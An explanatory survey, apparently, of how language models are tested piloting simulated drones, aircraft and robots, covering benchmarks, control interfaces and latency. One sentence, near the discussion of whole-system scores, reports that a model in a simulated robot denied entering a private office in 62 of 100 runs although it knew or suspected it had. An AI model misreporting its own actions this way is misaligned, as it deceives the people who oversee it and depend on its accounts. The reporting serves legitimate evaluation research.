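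Each task has a starting state, an instruction, rules for state changes, goals and safety limits. Some variables, such as warnings, are read-only, and others, such as switches, can be set by the model. A third group is hidden and changes only when the right conditions hold. The model can't simply declare a fire extinguished. It has to cut the power, close the vents and use the extinguisher. The same scheme fits the roof inspection:

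| Part of the task | Electrical fire in the Cessna | Roof inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fire warning lit | Drone 40 metres away, damage on the far slope |
| Model can read | Warnings, switch positions | Camera image, altitude, battery level |
| Model can change | Switches, vents, extinguisher | Position, heading, camera angle |
| Hidden | Whether the fire is burning | Type and place of the damage |
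| State change | Fire goes out when all conditions hold | Movement changes the view and drains the battery |
| Goal | Fire out, required systems restored | Correct report with a clear image |
| Safety limit | No outside air before the fire is out | Never within 2 metres of the house |

In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery on, so the fire kept burning. The model checked the warning light five times, and it was on each time. It supposed that the light might stay on until a reset, then opened the vents, restored the power and ended the episode. A multiple-choice question about the standby battery could have revealed the first mistake, but not the decision to continue despite the warning.

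The simulator enforces the order of actions in two ways. If the system can't work without a step, skipping it prevents the state change. If the order matters only for safety, the simulator carries out the dangerous command and records a violation without telling the model, and a later correction doesn't erase the violation. A drone simulator could similarly let the model fly too close to the roof, because blocking the movement would hide the model's poor judgement.

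The list of commands can give hints. In the roof inspection, a command called "photograph chimney" would suggest what to look for. Yuan and colleagues provide the same 12 tools in every task, including ones for weather and airport information, so that the tools don't reveal the emergency. The form of the commands can also affect performance. When Pardyl and colleagues replaced movements in coordinates with compass directions and distances, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate in the forest fell from 42.5% to 17.5%.

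### The step budget and the check for solvability

If a skilled pilot needs eight steps to inspect the roof, an eight-step limit would fail a model for one wrong turn. A 200-step limit would let the model photograph every surface from every side, so the episode would again test mostly recognition. A limit of about 20 steps would leave room to correct errors while still rewarding a sensible choice of views.

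Allowing more actions doesn't always help. When Pardyl and colleagues raised the limit from 10 actions to 20, the success rates of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pixtral Large each fell by 8 points in the city, while results in the forest changed little. An ideal agent could ignore the extra actions, but these models tended to get lost in longer episodes.

Step counts are comparable across benchmarks only if the benchmarks define a step the same way. *SkySearcher* (2026) allows 50 decisions in each of its 107 drone searches, and each decision sends the drone to a viewpoint that a planner suggested. AeroCopilotBench allows 48 turns, but a model can issue several commands in one turn. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51.4 commands in 13.4 turns, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 41.3 commands in 34.7 turns. On average, Gemini came much closer to the turn limit, although it issued fewer commands.

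Before accepting a task, Yuan and colleagues run two simple programs on it. One ends the episode without doing anything and must score zero. The other follows a reference solution and must reach every goal without breaking a safety limit. The first check exposes a problem in the roof inspection. Some roofs should be undamaged, and a program that immediately reports "no damage" will pass those episodes. The evaluator can prevent this by requiring clear images of every slope before accepting that report.

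A reference program shows only that the task can be solved by someone who already knows the answer, since the program could fly straight to the missing shingles. A person limited to the same images and commands as the model is a better check, because that person has to find the damage. FlySearch generates its scenes by software, and its human testers made 111 attempts on the easier city set and 51 on the harder one. They failed in more than a third of these attempts, but the totals don't show whether the testers made mistakes or some scenes were nearly impossible.

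### Aviation questions and cockpit tasks

Yuan and colleagues also used Claude to write 1,200 four-option questions from flight manuals, regulations and the two aircraft handbooks. Six models answered 74.4% to 89.2% of them correctly, but succeeded in 12.3% to 58.9% of the emergency episodes and ranked in a different order. Qwen3.5-397B scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on the questions, but succeeded in 18.7% of episodes compared with 46.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 12 models that attempted the cockpit tasks, with 72.6%, and succeeded in all three runs on 53.4% of the tasks. OpenAI has since released the stronger GPT-6 models.

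The difference between the two sets of scores doesn't isolate the effect of acting, because the questions cover eight areas of aviation knowledge and the tasks cover 12 emergency scenarios. The cockpit tasks are also graded more strictly. In two-thirds of the failed episodes, the model achieved every critical goal, such as putting out the fire, but missed some other required setting.

Repeated runs give better evidence that knowledge wasn't the only problem. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in another run of the same task, so the models could produce those steps but didn't do so reliably. A model might also recognize missing shingles in every photograph and still skip the far slope of the roof in one inspection out of three, so the evaluator has to run each inspection several times.

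### Variation and memorized tasks

One house provides only one episode, which a model could pass by luck or because its developer had trained it on that episode. The evaluator can vary the starting position, the light, the shape of the roof, and the type and location of the damage. The correct answer has to vary as well as the scenery, because if the damage is always beside the chimney, a model trained on the practice scenes can learn to look there first.

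FlySearch generates its scenes from a numerical seed. The seed and settings determine the drone's starting height, the target's type and location and, in the forest, the sun's position and the density of trees and rocks. The city has more than 30,000 possible target locations. Pardyl and colleagues published fixed sets of scenes so that every model could be tested on the same ones, but developers can also train on them. An evaluator can publish the generator and some practice seeds, keep the test seeds private and replace them after use.

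New seeds don't prevent a model from adapting to a particular simulated world. Pardyl and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on 6,750 generated forest scenarios. Its success rate rose from 6.0% to 57.0% on separate forest scenes and from 1.5% to 27.0% in the city, which it had never seen. On the harder city searches, it stayed at zero. The city is also harder for some untrained models, so the smaller gain there is only partly a failure to generalize. Still, an evaluator who tested only new forest scenes would have overestimated what the model had learned about searching. For roofs, this means keeping whole neighbourhoods and building styles out of the practice scenes.

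The label "held-out" doesn't guarantee this separation. Navaratnarajah and colleagues label 80 of their 120 missions "held-out", but they reserve them for future training, and these missions include some in all three environments used by the main test. Variants of one task also provide less evidence than separate tasks. The 73 cockpit tasks come from 12 templates, and GLM-5.1 leads GLM-5.2 by 7.3 points when every task counts equally but trails by 1.4 points when every template counts equally.

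Yuan and colleagues can't rule out that the aircraft handbooks were in the models' training data, since the handbooks are public. Prior knowledge can also cause errors. Three of the four models whose failures they examined in detail shut the cowl flap, an air outlet, during an engine fire. The models reasoned that this would starve the flames, but the Piper procedure is to open the flap.

Requiring a new strategy protects against memorization better than changing the scenery does. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, in which an agent controls a simulated robot and has to discover how to build a given structure from blocks. Agents using models such as GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash placed some blocks but failed the hard tasks. An evaluator who invents a new structure can be sure it was not in the training data, but similar puzzles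 may have been.

### Visual realism, physics, speed and repeatability

A roof inspection depends on fine visual detail and hardly at all on contact forces. FlySearch suits this kind of task. It renders nearly photorealistic images with the Unreal game engine but simulates only basic physics, such as collisions. Landing on the roof would depend more on the wind near the surface and the grip of the drone's feet than on the texture of the shingles.

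Developers can also use different simulators for different parts of a job. *Ludi0.1* tests a household robot's conversations and errands in generated homes, each with a fixed code that lets the evaluator reproduce it exactly. Its developers use their more detailed Isaac Sim model for grasping, and they adjusted that model to match recordings of the real robot. The adjustment reduced the error in the hand's joint angles from about 7.6 to 2.5 degrees.

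A more detailed simulation usually takes longer to run. At SkySearcher's cruising speed of 2 metres per second, a drone needs 50 seconds to fly 100 metres. A simulator can avoid that wait by moving the camera straight to its destination, but it then leaves out any gust or obstacle on the way. Gusts and passing cars make a scene more realistic, but they can give one model an easier flight than another unless the simulator repeats them exactly. The simulated cockpit has no images or aerodynamics, and the same commands always produce the same result, so Yuan and colleagues can replay any run to check its score.

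Evaluators can also rebuild real places in simulation. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) turns a single video into a simulated scene with separate, movable objects, and scores in these simulations agreed closely with those of real robots. The system can also add a photorealistic background and generate variants with different objects, layouts and tasks. However, a vision-language model estimates properties such as mass and friction, so an object can look right and still slide or tip over incorrectly.

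For the inspection, a video of a real house would supply moss, stains and shadows that an artist might not think to add. The evaluator would still have to add and remove damage to create different episodes. The footage would also need close views. If the real camera never came nearer than 30 metres, flying the simulated drone to within 5 metres would reveal no more real detail, so the model would gain nothing from choosing a better view.

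## How the choice of controls changes the result

After setting up the scene and the task, the evaluator has to decide how the model will control the machine. With one interface, the model controls a four-legged robot by setting twelve forces, one for each joint. With another, it gives a command such as "walk forward at half a metre per second", and a separate controller works out the forces. The model then has to solve very little of the problem of walking, even if the floor, the goal and the scoring are identical.

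The robot tests that Anthropic published in July 2026 are part of Embody, a benchmark that compares control interfaces. Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies. The simulated machines were the Unitree Go2 quadruped with 12 joints, the Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, a robot arm on a fixed base, and three simple toys. Most combinations of model and setting had 35 trials. Some had more, including 100 for a suite of navigation tasks and 200 for the main set of arm tasks.

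### The levels of control

The table lists the usual arrangements, roughly in order of how much of the movement the model has to work out itself.

| Level of control | What the model receives | What it outputs | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor forces | Joint readings, sometimes images | A force for every joint at every step | Predicting how a body will move and correcting it at once |
| Hand movements | Camera images and gripper readings | The hand's next movement or position | Locating objects in space |
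| Code control | A description of the robot and the results of earlier runs | A program that operates the robot | Turning a control method into code and debugging it |
| Training a policy | A simulator, computing time and training results | A reward function, a network and a training schedule | Defining the goal and managing a training run |
| Steering a policy | Images from the robot's camera | A speed and direction, or an instruction in words | Navigation and planning |
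| Supervising a policy | Images and the policy's proposed action | Approval, an edit or a replacement | Judging when the policy is wrong |

Researchers use the term "direct control" for more than one of these kinds of control. Berman and colleagues use it for motor forces on legged robots but for hand movements on the arm. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) uses it whenever a general-purpose model writes the numerical commands itself. Asking for the hand to move 5 cm to the left is much easier than choosing the joint angles that move it there. Standard software can calculate the joint angles from the requested hand movement, which roboticists call inverse kinematics.

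A model may also switch to a different level of control without being told to. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra for joint angles. It chose them directly only about 30% of the time, and usually wrote code to calculate them from a hand position. It succeeded in 43.3% of episodes when it was allowed to use this shortcut, and in 20.0% when the researchers blocked it.

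Under code control, the model takes no part while its program runs. The program handles only the cases it checks for, as *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) points out. If a cup slips and the code never checks the gripper, the robot carries on without the cup, and the model can fix the program only afterwards. The finished program can still be very reliable. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026), programs developed with Claude Opus 5.5 ran a real two-armed robot without further help from the model.

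Reinforcement learning trains a policy by having a network try actions, receive a numerical reward and gradually change to get more of it. In Embody, the models wrote the reward function, designed the network and set the training schedule. They had 90 minutes for a toy machine and four hours for a legged robot. A model that can reason correctly about balance can still fail at this, for example by rewarding only height, which a robot can gain by jumping.

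*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes another way for a language model to produce a policy. The language model, which can read the simulator's exact state, writes a program, and the program's runs become training examples for π0.5, the VLA from the VRBench kitchen test. Training on those runs raised π0.5's success rate from 0% to 53%.

### Forces, programs and training runs

Two of Embody's toy tasks, balancing a pendulum and controlling a one-legged hopper, are standard exercises that appear often in training data. Berman and colleagues therefore invented a third, TwinFlipper, which resembles a pinball machine. The model operates the flippers until the ball drops past them, and its score is the total time the ball spends above a set height without touching anything. Hitting the ball as hard as possible produces some airtime, but careful, repeated bounces produce much more.

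Every model did badly at TwinFlipper when it had to choose each action itself. When the models wrote programs instead, newer Claude models did not start much better than older ones but improved far more from one attempt to the next. Training a policy generally went worse than writing a program, and only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent TwinFlipper policy. It was relatively weak through the other interfaces, so an evaluator who tested only one could have ranked it near the top or well down the list, depending on the interface.

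The models had to keep the legged robots balanced from an upright start and make them stand up from a collapsed pose. The simulator paused while a model chose its next forces, so slow replies didn't affect its performance. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 could balance the quadruped but couldn't make it stand up. When they used a program to control the quadruped, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview balanced it for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stability.

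However, few models balanced the quadruped robustly at the first attempt, and Opus 4.6 never got it to stand when its starting positions included lying on its back. The humanoid was harder, and no model ever stood it up from a collapsed pose, whether by choosing forces, writing a program or training a policy.

For the arm, the models chose hand movements in 40 kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement they received images and force readings, but never the coordinates of objects. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. Mythos Preview had the highest, completing 11 of 200 episodes. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but finished fewer tasks because it made more mistakes.

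### Steering a robot that can already walk

Berman and colleagues also gave the models a pretrained walking policy for the quadruped. The models set its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, and in most tasks received images from its front camera. The policy took care of balance. They used this interface for eleven tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
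| Find the X | Walk to a table with a blue X, about 8 metres away | Goal-seeking |
| Visual search | Find a red sphere hidden in a walled arena | Systematic search |
| Colour sequence | Visit coloured circles in a given order | Working memory |
| Return home | Follow markers to a goal, then walk back after they vanish | Memory of the route |
| Maze | Get through an unfamiliar maze without a map | Navigation by camera |
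| Invisible walls | Reach a visible goal when unseen walls block the way | Replanning |
| Obstacle course | Pass through gaps of different widths | Knowledge of the robot's size |
| One-shot course | Plan every movement from a map, with no camera | Planning without feedback |
| Drift detection | Patrol four points while software corrupts the commands | Self-monitoring |
| Turn correction | Notice that a turn fell short and complete it | Use of feedback |
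| Explore and report | Explore an arena, then answer questions about its layout | Spatial memory |

Mythos Preview scored 54.1 out of 100 on the whole suite at its highest reasoning setting and 40.2 at a low one. Opus 4.6 varied much less, scoring between 37.8 and 40.4 whether it used no reasoning, a fixed reasoning budget or its highest setting. Models could often reach a simple goal, but they reliably failed when they had to track the robot's position for a long time or plan a long route without feedback. Their weaknesses also differed. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 24 points at correcting turns, but scored 3% on invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

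The evaluator could measure these weaknesses because a walking policy controlled the motors. If the models had controlled the motors, the robot would usually have fallen before it reached the first corner of the maze, and the evaluator would have learned nothing about navigation.

### Supervising a policy that moves an arm

On the 40 kitchen tasks, the models also supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA). MolmoAct proposed each arm movement, and the supervising model could accept, edit or replace the proposal. Every model did far better this way than when it controlled the arm unaided, but substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview was the best at controlling the arm unaided, but it was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode sound proposals too often.

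A model could do well on these tasks by always following MolmoAct, so a high score isn't evidence of good judgement. Berman and colleagues therefore made three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't complete. Older Claude models and GPT-5.4 still followed it fairly closely. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less, which suggests they noticed it was failing, but they could seldom correct it. Only Mythos Preview completed a sizeable share of the new tasks.

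Its readiness to override the VLA probably helped here. But each model had only 36 trials on the new tasks, so a success rate of 25% (9 trials) would have a 95% interval of about 14% to 41%.

A later study, *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), found that a model and a policy together can outperform either one alone. It tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated two-armed mobile robot, with 26 tasks and 510 episodes. Astra could move the hands itself or give control to a trained policy for up to ten seconds at a time. The two policies were π0.5 and InternW0-Δ, which is a world action model, meaning it also learned to predict how the scene will change.

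| Policy | Policy alone | Astra alone | Together | Better of the two on each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41.4% | 46.7% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | 49.2% | 46.7% | 56.0% | 60.8% |

The last column, calculated in hindsight, gives the success rate of using only Astra or only the policy on each task, whichever did better. The combination of the two fell short of that rate partly because Astra delegated without much regard for the policy's ability. On seven tasks where π0.5 alone succeeded at most 10% of the time, Astra let it carry out 60% of the steps, compared with 71% on the tasks π0.5 was good at.

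The interface was also a problem because Astra couldn't use it to assign the policy only part of a task. The policy always tried to carry out the whole instruction. After taking back control, Astra often failed to keep the gripper closed on an object the policy had picked up. On the Shop task, InternW0-Δ succeeded in 60% of episodes alone and in 5% when combined with Astra.

Several differences could explain why supervision helped in this study but hurt on Embody's familiar tasks. Astra is a stronger model than those in Embody. It handed over whole stretches of movement, whereas the models in Embody judged each proposed action. The policies in this study also failed about half the time, so intervening could help more than it could with MolmoAct, which was already competent at the familiar tasks.

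### Perception aids and the bottleneck

A model can fail to pick up a plate because it misjudges where the plate is or because it can't control the arm. To find out which mattered more, Berman and colleagues supplied extra visual information on ten of the kitchen tasks, with five episodes each. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects made little difference. Every model did considerably better with a cursor, a small red X that it could place on the gripper camera's image to ask what was under it and how far away that was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview succeeded in 16 of 50 episodes (32%), up from 3 (6%).

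A depth map also contains the distance to the plate, but the model has to read it from a picture. The cursor returned a number for the relevant point, and the models could use that number to guide the arm, so much of their difficulty must have been in converting an image into a position in space. However, the cursor also identified the object, and a real robot would need a depth sensor and recognition software to do the same.

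Navigation results also changed with the information and camera view the models were given. A compass showing the robot's heading in degrees improved every configuration that Berman and colleagues tried. A depth overlay did little and slightly hurt the stronger models, and a crosshair in the middle of the image had almost no effect. Replacing the front camera with a view from behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

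Newer models get more information from images. When written descriptions replaced the images, older Claude models improved, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. Memory of the whole episode seemed to matter less for the robot arm than for navigation. When Berman and colleagues deleted all but the first ten turns and the last six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 showed a statistically significant drop in performance.

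Wu and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, misjudged the position of target objects by an average of 14.1 cm in images 224 pixels wide and 9.1 cm in images 640 pixels wide. When a grasp failed, the gripper was on average 11.0 cm from its target. These distances are similar, which suggests that Astra often moved the gripper accurately to the wrong place, but doesn't prove that the misjudged positions caused the misses.

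Some tasks require more than knowing where things are. In EBench, Astra succeeded in only 11.3% of episodes on the tasks that needed the most precision. Whenever it failed to insert a peg into a hole, it had already brought the peg to the right location. Yao and colleagues attribute such failures to clearances and contact points that Astra couldn't infer precisely enough from images.

### Newer models and a better interface

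Embody's published results predate GPT-6 Astra, and its figure of 5.5% for direct arm control no longer represents the best models. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks with 50 episodes each. Astra chose target positions for the robot's hands, and ordinary software planned the joint movements. Its average success rate was 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 reached only 0.88% through the same interface, so the interface can't explain the gap between the two models.

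By November 2026, general-purpose language models held the first two places in the robot policy ranking in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Astra's lead over the trained policies was small and varied by task. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of episodes, while no trained policy exceeded 0.7%, but it built a tower in only 2%, compared with 78.7% for the best trained policy. The language models received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies did not, and this may have contributed to the lead.

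In Embody, no model could get the humanoid to stand up. Artificial Analysis used the same type of humanoid in November 2026, and every model walked it to the goal in every navigation episode. The ten tasks in that test did not include standing up from a collapse, so the result doesn't show that models have overcome the earlier failure. A fair comparison would also require both interfaces to leave the same amount of balancing to the model.

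Wu and colleagues did the reverse of the RoboDojo comparison. They kept GPT-6 Astra and a set of 20 simulated arm tasks, ran each task three times, and changed the interface step by step:

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Joint angles, 15 control steps per command, small images | 43.3% |
| Hand positions instead of joint angles | 43.3% |
| 8 control steps per command | 58.3% |
| More reasoning | 65.0% |
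| Larger images | 83.3% |
| Option to send several actions at once | 90.0% |
| A VLA proposes each action and Astra refines it | 96.7% |

The last improvement, from 54 successes out of 60 to 58, could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also chose each setting by its results on these same tasks, which inflates the final figure. On the full benchmark of 120 tasks, the finished system succeeded in 83.3% of episodes. SenseNova-RoboRSI, another group's system that also used Astra, succeeded in 57.1%, so the software around the model can change the success rate by 26 percentage points.

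Adding a VLA could also lower performance. When Astra had to decide at each step whether to act itself or delegate to the VLA, its success rate fell from 90.0% to 58.3%, because it delegated most actions even when the VLA was unreliable.

### A score for the whole system

A statement such as "Mythos Preview completes 5.5% of kitchen tasks" is incomplete unless it names the interface and the robot. Embody also has an overall score that averages over robots and interfaces. Mythos Preview scored 0.389 and Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115. Because the score is an average, it is useful for tracking progress between models, but it doesn't predict how well a model will operate a particular robot.

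Berman and colleagues warn that safety assessments of a model alone will understate what the complete system can do. Walking policies are available for most commercial quadrupeds, and anyone who connects a language model to such a robot will probably use one. Connecting a model to a robot can also change how the model behaves, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues found when they moved everyday situations from text to a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 runs with the robot, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

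Powerful tools create the opposite risk, because the score may mostly measure the tools. If the interface includes a function that stacks objects in a given order, a model can pass a stacking test with one line of code. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on seven robot-arm tasks, which the models performed by writing code. The models had either high-level functions written by people or the low-level functions from which those are built, such as software that finds an object in an image. Average success fell steadily as the researchers removed the high-level functions. They recommend judging general-purpose models mainly by how they perform with the low-level functions.

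More feedback can make up for having only low-level functions. When Gemini 3 Pro could run some code, read a description of what had changed and try again, it did about as well with low-level functions as with high-level ones. Fu and colleagues then gave it nine helper functions drawn from successful programs by all twelve models. This raised its score further, but the higher score doesn't reflect Gemini's ability alone.

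To assess a planned deployment, the evaluator should give the model the same tools the deployed robot will have. Low-level functions are better for comparing the models themselves, because they leave more of the work to the model.

Running the tools without the model shows how much the model contributes. In EBench, π0.5 succeeded in 41.4% of episodes alone and 53.0% with Astra, a gain of 11.6 points. On Embody's familiar kitchen tasks, the tools did better alone than with any of the models, even though the models' supervised results look high compared with 5.5%.

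A walking policy does nothing without commands, so the evaluator can compare the language model with a simple script that goes straight and turns when blocked. If the script gets through a maze as often as the model does, the maze is a poor test of the model.

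## Model delay and the simulator's clock

While a model chooses a real drone's next command, the drone stays in the air and any moving target keeps moving. In a simulator, the evaluator decides how much simulated time passes during that wait. This matters because latency, the delay between an observation and the action chosen in response to it, ranges from about half a second for a small model to over a minute for a large one that reasons at length.

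### Three ways to run the clock

In the first design, the simulator stops after sending an image and resumes when the command arrives. A model that takes two seconds to respond gets the same score as one that sends identical commands in 20 milliseconds, so the test measures the quality of the model's decisions without the effects of delay.

In the second design, the simulator charges for each reply at a fixed rate, however long the reply really took. *GPTNT* (2026), in which models work together to defuse a bomb in a video game, has a mode that stops the bomb's clock while a model writes and then moves it forward by a set amount per turn. This tests whether a model copes with a known delay, and the charge is the same on every computer. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, charge by length instead. If a model generates n tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and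 write) before acting, its action takes effect after

Δt = n / 64 seconds

so a reply of 320 tokens costs five simulated seconds. A model that thinks for longer acts later, but a slow server doesn't count against it.

In the third design, the simulated world runs in real time, so the score depends on the computer, the network connection and the server load as well as the model. An evaluator can get nearly the same result by timing each reply and advancing the simulator by that amount. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) does this for simulated driving, with the car keeping its last steering, throttle and brake settings for as many steps as the reply took.

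Tang and colleagues compared the three designs on 50 web and game tasks, such as winning a live auction or steering a snake towards apples. These are the results with high reasoning effort:

| Clock | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| World waits for the model | 70% | 70% |
| 64 tokens cost one second | 30% | 34% |
| Real time | 14% | 24% |

Two models that tie when the simulator pauses for their responses can therefore differ in real time, although the 10-point gap here amounts to only five tasks. Most of the loss in performance remains when the delay is calculated from the number of tokens, so slow servers can't explain all of it. The size of that loss depends on the assumed rate of 64 tokens per second, which the researchers chose to resemble practical generation speeds. More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the simulator paused, but had mixed effects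 with real-time or token-based delays.

### The case for pausing and the case against it

The Embody benchmark shows why an evaluator might pause the simulator. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's motors in real time requires a decision about every 12 milliseconds. Without reasoning, the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds per decision. In that time, the robot would have needed about 200 to 400 new commands.

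In real time, every model would have let the robot fall, so the test would not have shown which models could balance it given enough time. Pausing the simulator revealed differences between them. Berman and colleagues expect models to get faster, and they treat the paused result as an estimate of the best today's models could do if they ran faster.

That estimate assumes that a model can become about 200 times faster without losing ability. Developers often gain speed by using a smaller model or less reasoning, and either could change the model's decisions. A motor control score measured with the simulator paused is therefore an upper limit and weak evidence of what anyone could deploy now.

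For the robot arm, Berman and colleagues let the simulator run between calls. An arm on a fixed base doesn't fall over while the model generates a response, and a plate on a counter stays where it is. Delay mostly makes such a task take longer, which may be acceptable in a laboratory.

Pausing the simulator also helps researchers who are trying to make a policy faster. *RAVEL* (2026) presents a quicker way to run vision-language-action models and tests it on two robot-arm benchmarks that pause while the model computes each reply. Faster reactions can't make up for clumsier movements in these benchmarks, so the test shows whether the speedup reduced the model's skill.

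The argument against pausing the simulator while a model decides is that it makes slow systems look better than they are. In *RTNav*, Lee, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran six existing navigation agents in simulated homes, where each had to find a named object. When the simulator paused for decisions, an agent had 500 steps. In real time, it had 500 seconds and each step took one second of movement, so an agent that decided instantly could have taken 500 steps in either case.

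BeliefMapNav, which builds a detailed 3D map of where the object might be, fell from 65.5% to 27.3% on the benchmark's 2,000 episodes, dropping from first place to last. L3MVN, a much lighter system, fell only from 47.9% to 47.7%.

Most of this loss probably came from running out of time, because nothing in these homes moved except the robot. An agent that thinks for two seconds before each one-second movement makes about 167 moves in 500 seconds instead of 500. If the robot or its surroundings keep moving during the delay, the next command is also based on an old view, and a robot that follows its last command while it waits may go too far. At the 30 simulation steps per second that Lee and colleagues used, a decision that takes one second takes effect 30 steps after the image it was based on.

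Lee and colleagues also built an agent that doesn't wait for its vision-language model. Its object detector, map and steering run continuously, and it consults the model only to choose where to explore or to confirm a possible find. It succeeded in 61.8% of the episodes when run in real time. A test that always pauses while the model computes gives developers no reason to build a system this way.

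### DroneCATS in simulation

DroneCATS, the benchmark in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, measures how delay affects models that pilot drones. The model receives an instruction such as "go to the black SUV", the current camera image and a list of its last five actions. It replies with one of four actions. "Go" gives a point in the image and a distance, and the drone flies towards that point. "Rotate" turns the drone by up to 90 degrees. "Think" keeps the drone hovering, and the model must then fill in a short plan before its next action. The model uses "Finished" to declare that the drone has arrived.

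The target starts either in view or behind the drone and either stays still or moves, which gives four task types: approach (in view, still), search (behind, still), track (in view, moving) and search + track (behind, moving). Each type has 20 episodes, and every model flew each episode twice, for 160 flights per model. A flight succeeds if the model declares arrival while the target is visible and within 5 metres, or 2.5 metres indoors. The simulator keeps running while the model chooses its next action.

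| Model | Median delay per step | Still targets | Moving targets | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 77.5% | 51.2% | 64.4% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 s | 55.0% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 s | 46.2% | 63.8% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 s | 52.5% | 40.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 s | 52.5% | 26.2% | 39.4% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 0.6 s | 35.0% | 27.5% | 31.2% |
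| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 s | 23.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0 s | 8.8% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.8 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0.6 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash beat GPT-5 by 31 points on still targets but trailed it by almost 13 on moving ones. This 44-point swing is too large to be chance, and the NAVER Cloud team attributes it to GPT-5's shorter delay. But a short delay wasn't enough for Qwen3.5-9B, which replied as quickly as GPT-5 and came close enough to the target in 63.1% of its flights, but usually failed to declare that it had arrived.

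Outdoors, moving targets travel at 0.3 metres per second, so a target moves 1.05 metres during a 3.5-second step by Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.18 metres during a 0.6-second step by the fine-tuned model.

That metre matters even though the drone only has to come within 5 metres of the target, because the drone also needs time to fly. Each step takes 2.5 seconds and covers at most 3 metres. With Gemini's delay, a full cycle takes 6 seconds. A target moving straight away covers 1.8 metres in that time, so the drone gains 1.2 metres. With the small model, the cycle takes 3.1 seconds and the drone gains about 2.1 metres, so it closes the distance more than three times as fast. Gemini can still catch the target within the 300-second limit, but it takes longer to recover from each wrong turn.

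Extra deliberation has the same drawback. When the team removed the "think" action, the average success rate on moving targets rose from 29.1% to 37.8%. Part of that gain may have come from a change to the prompt, in which the team told stuck models to turn or move instead. Showing the models their previous five views made most of them slower, and the average success rate on moving targets for the nine models without special training fell from 29.3% to 21.7%.

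### Why a small model led in real flight

The team then used five of the ten models to fly a DJI Tello, a small quadcopter, in two rooms. Each model made five flights per task type, with targets that included an egg, an umbrella, a person and another drone. An observer judged whether the drone was within 1.5 metres of the target when the model signalled arrival.

| Model | Simulation, all tasks | Real flight, all tasks | Real, still targets | Real, moving targets |
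|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 31.2% | 55% | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64.4% | 45% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.2% | 30% | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2% | 10% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Cosmos3-Edge-2B, an Nvidia model with 2 billion parameters, was fast from the start but never signalled that it had arrived. The team trained it on public photographs with depth measurements, none of them from the benchmark, and used simple rules to label each one with the correct action. One rule was that the action should be "finished" if the target was within 5 metres and filled enough of the image. After training, the model almost always signalled arrival when it reached a target, and its delay was still 0.6 seconds.

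Delay was a bigger problem on the real drone, even though the moving targets travelled at only 0.15 metres per second. The Tello covers at most 1.5 metres per step, and within about 2.5 metres of the target the controller shortens this to 0.9 metres, which takes 1.5 seconds. If Gemini again needs 3.5 seconds to reply, the cycle takes 5 seconds. A target moving straight away covers 0.75 metres in that time, so the drone gets only 15 centimetres closer. With the small model, the cycle takes 2.1 seconds and the drone gets almost 60 centimetres closer. The Tello's video and command links also add a delay to every step, and one extra second per step would cancel the drone's gain with Gemini.

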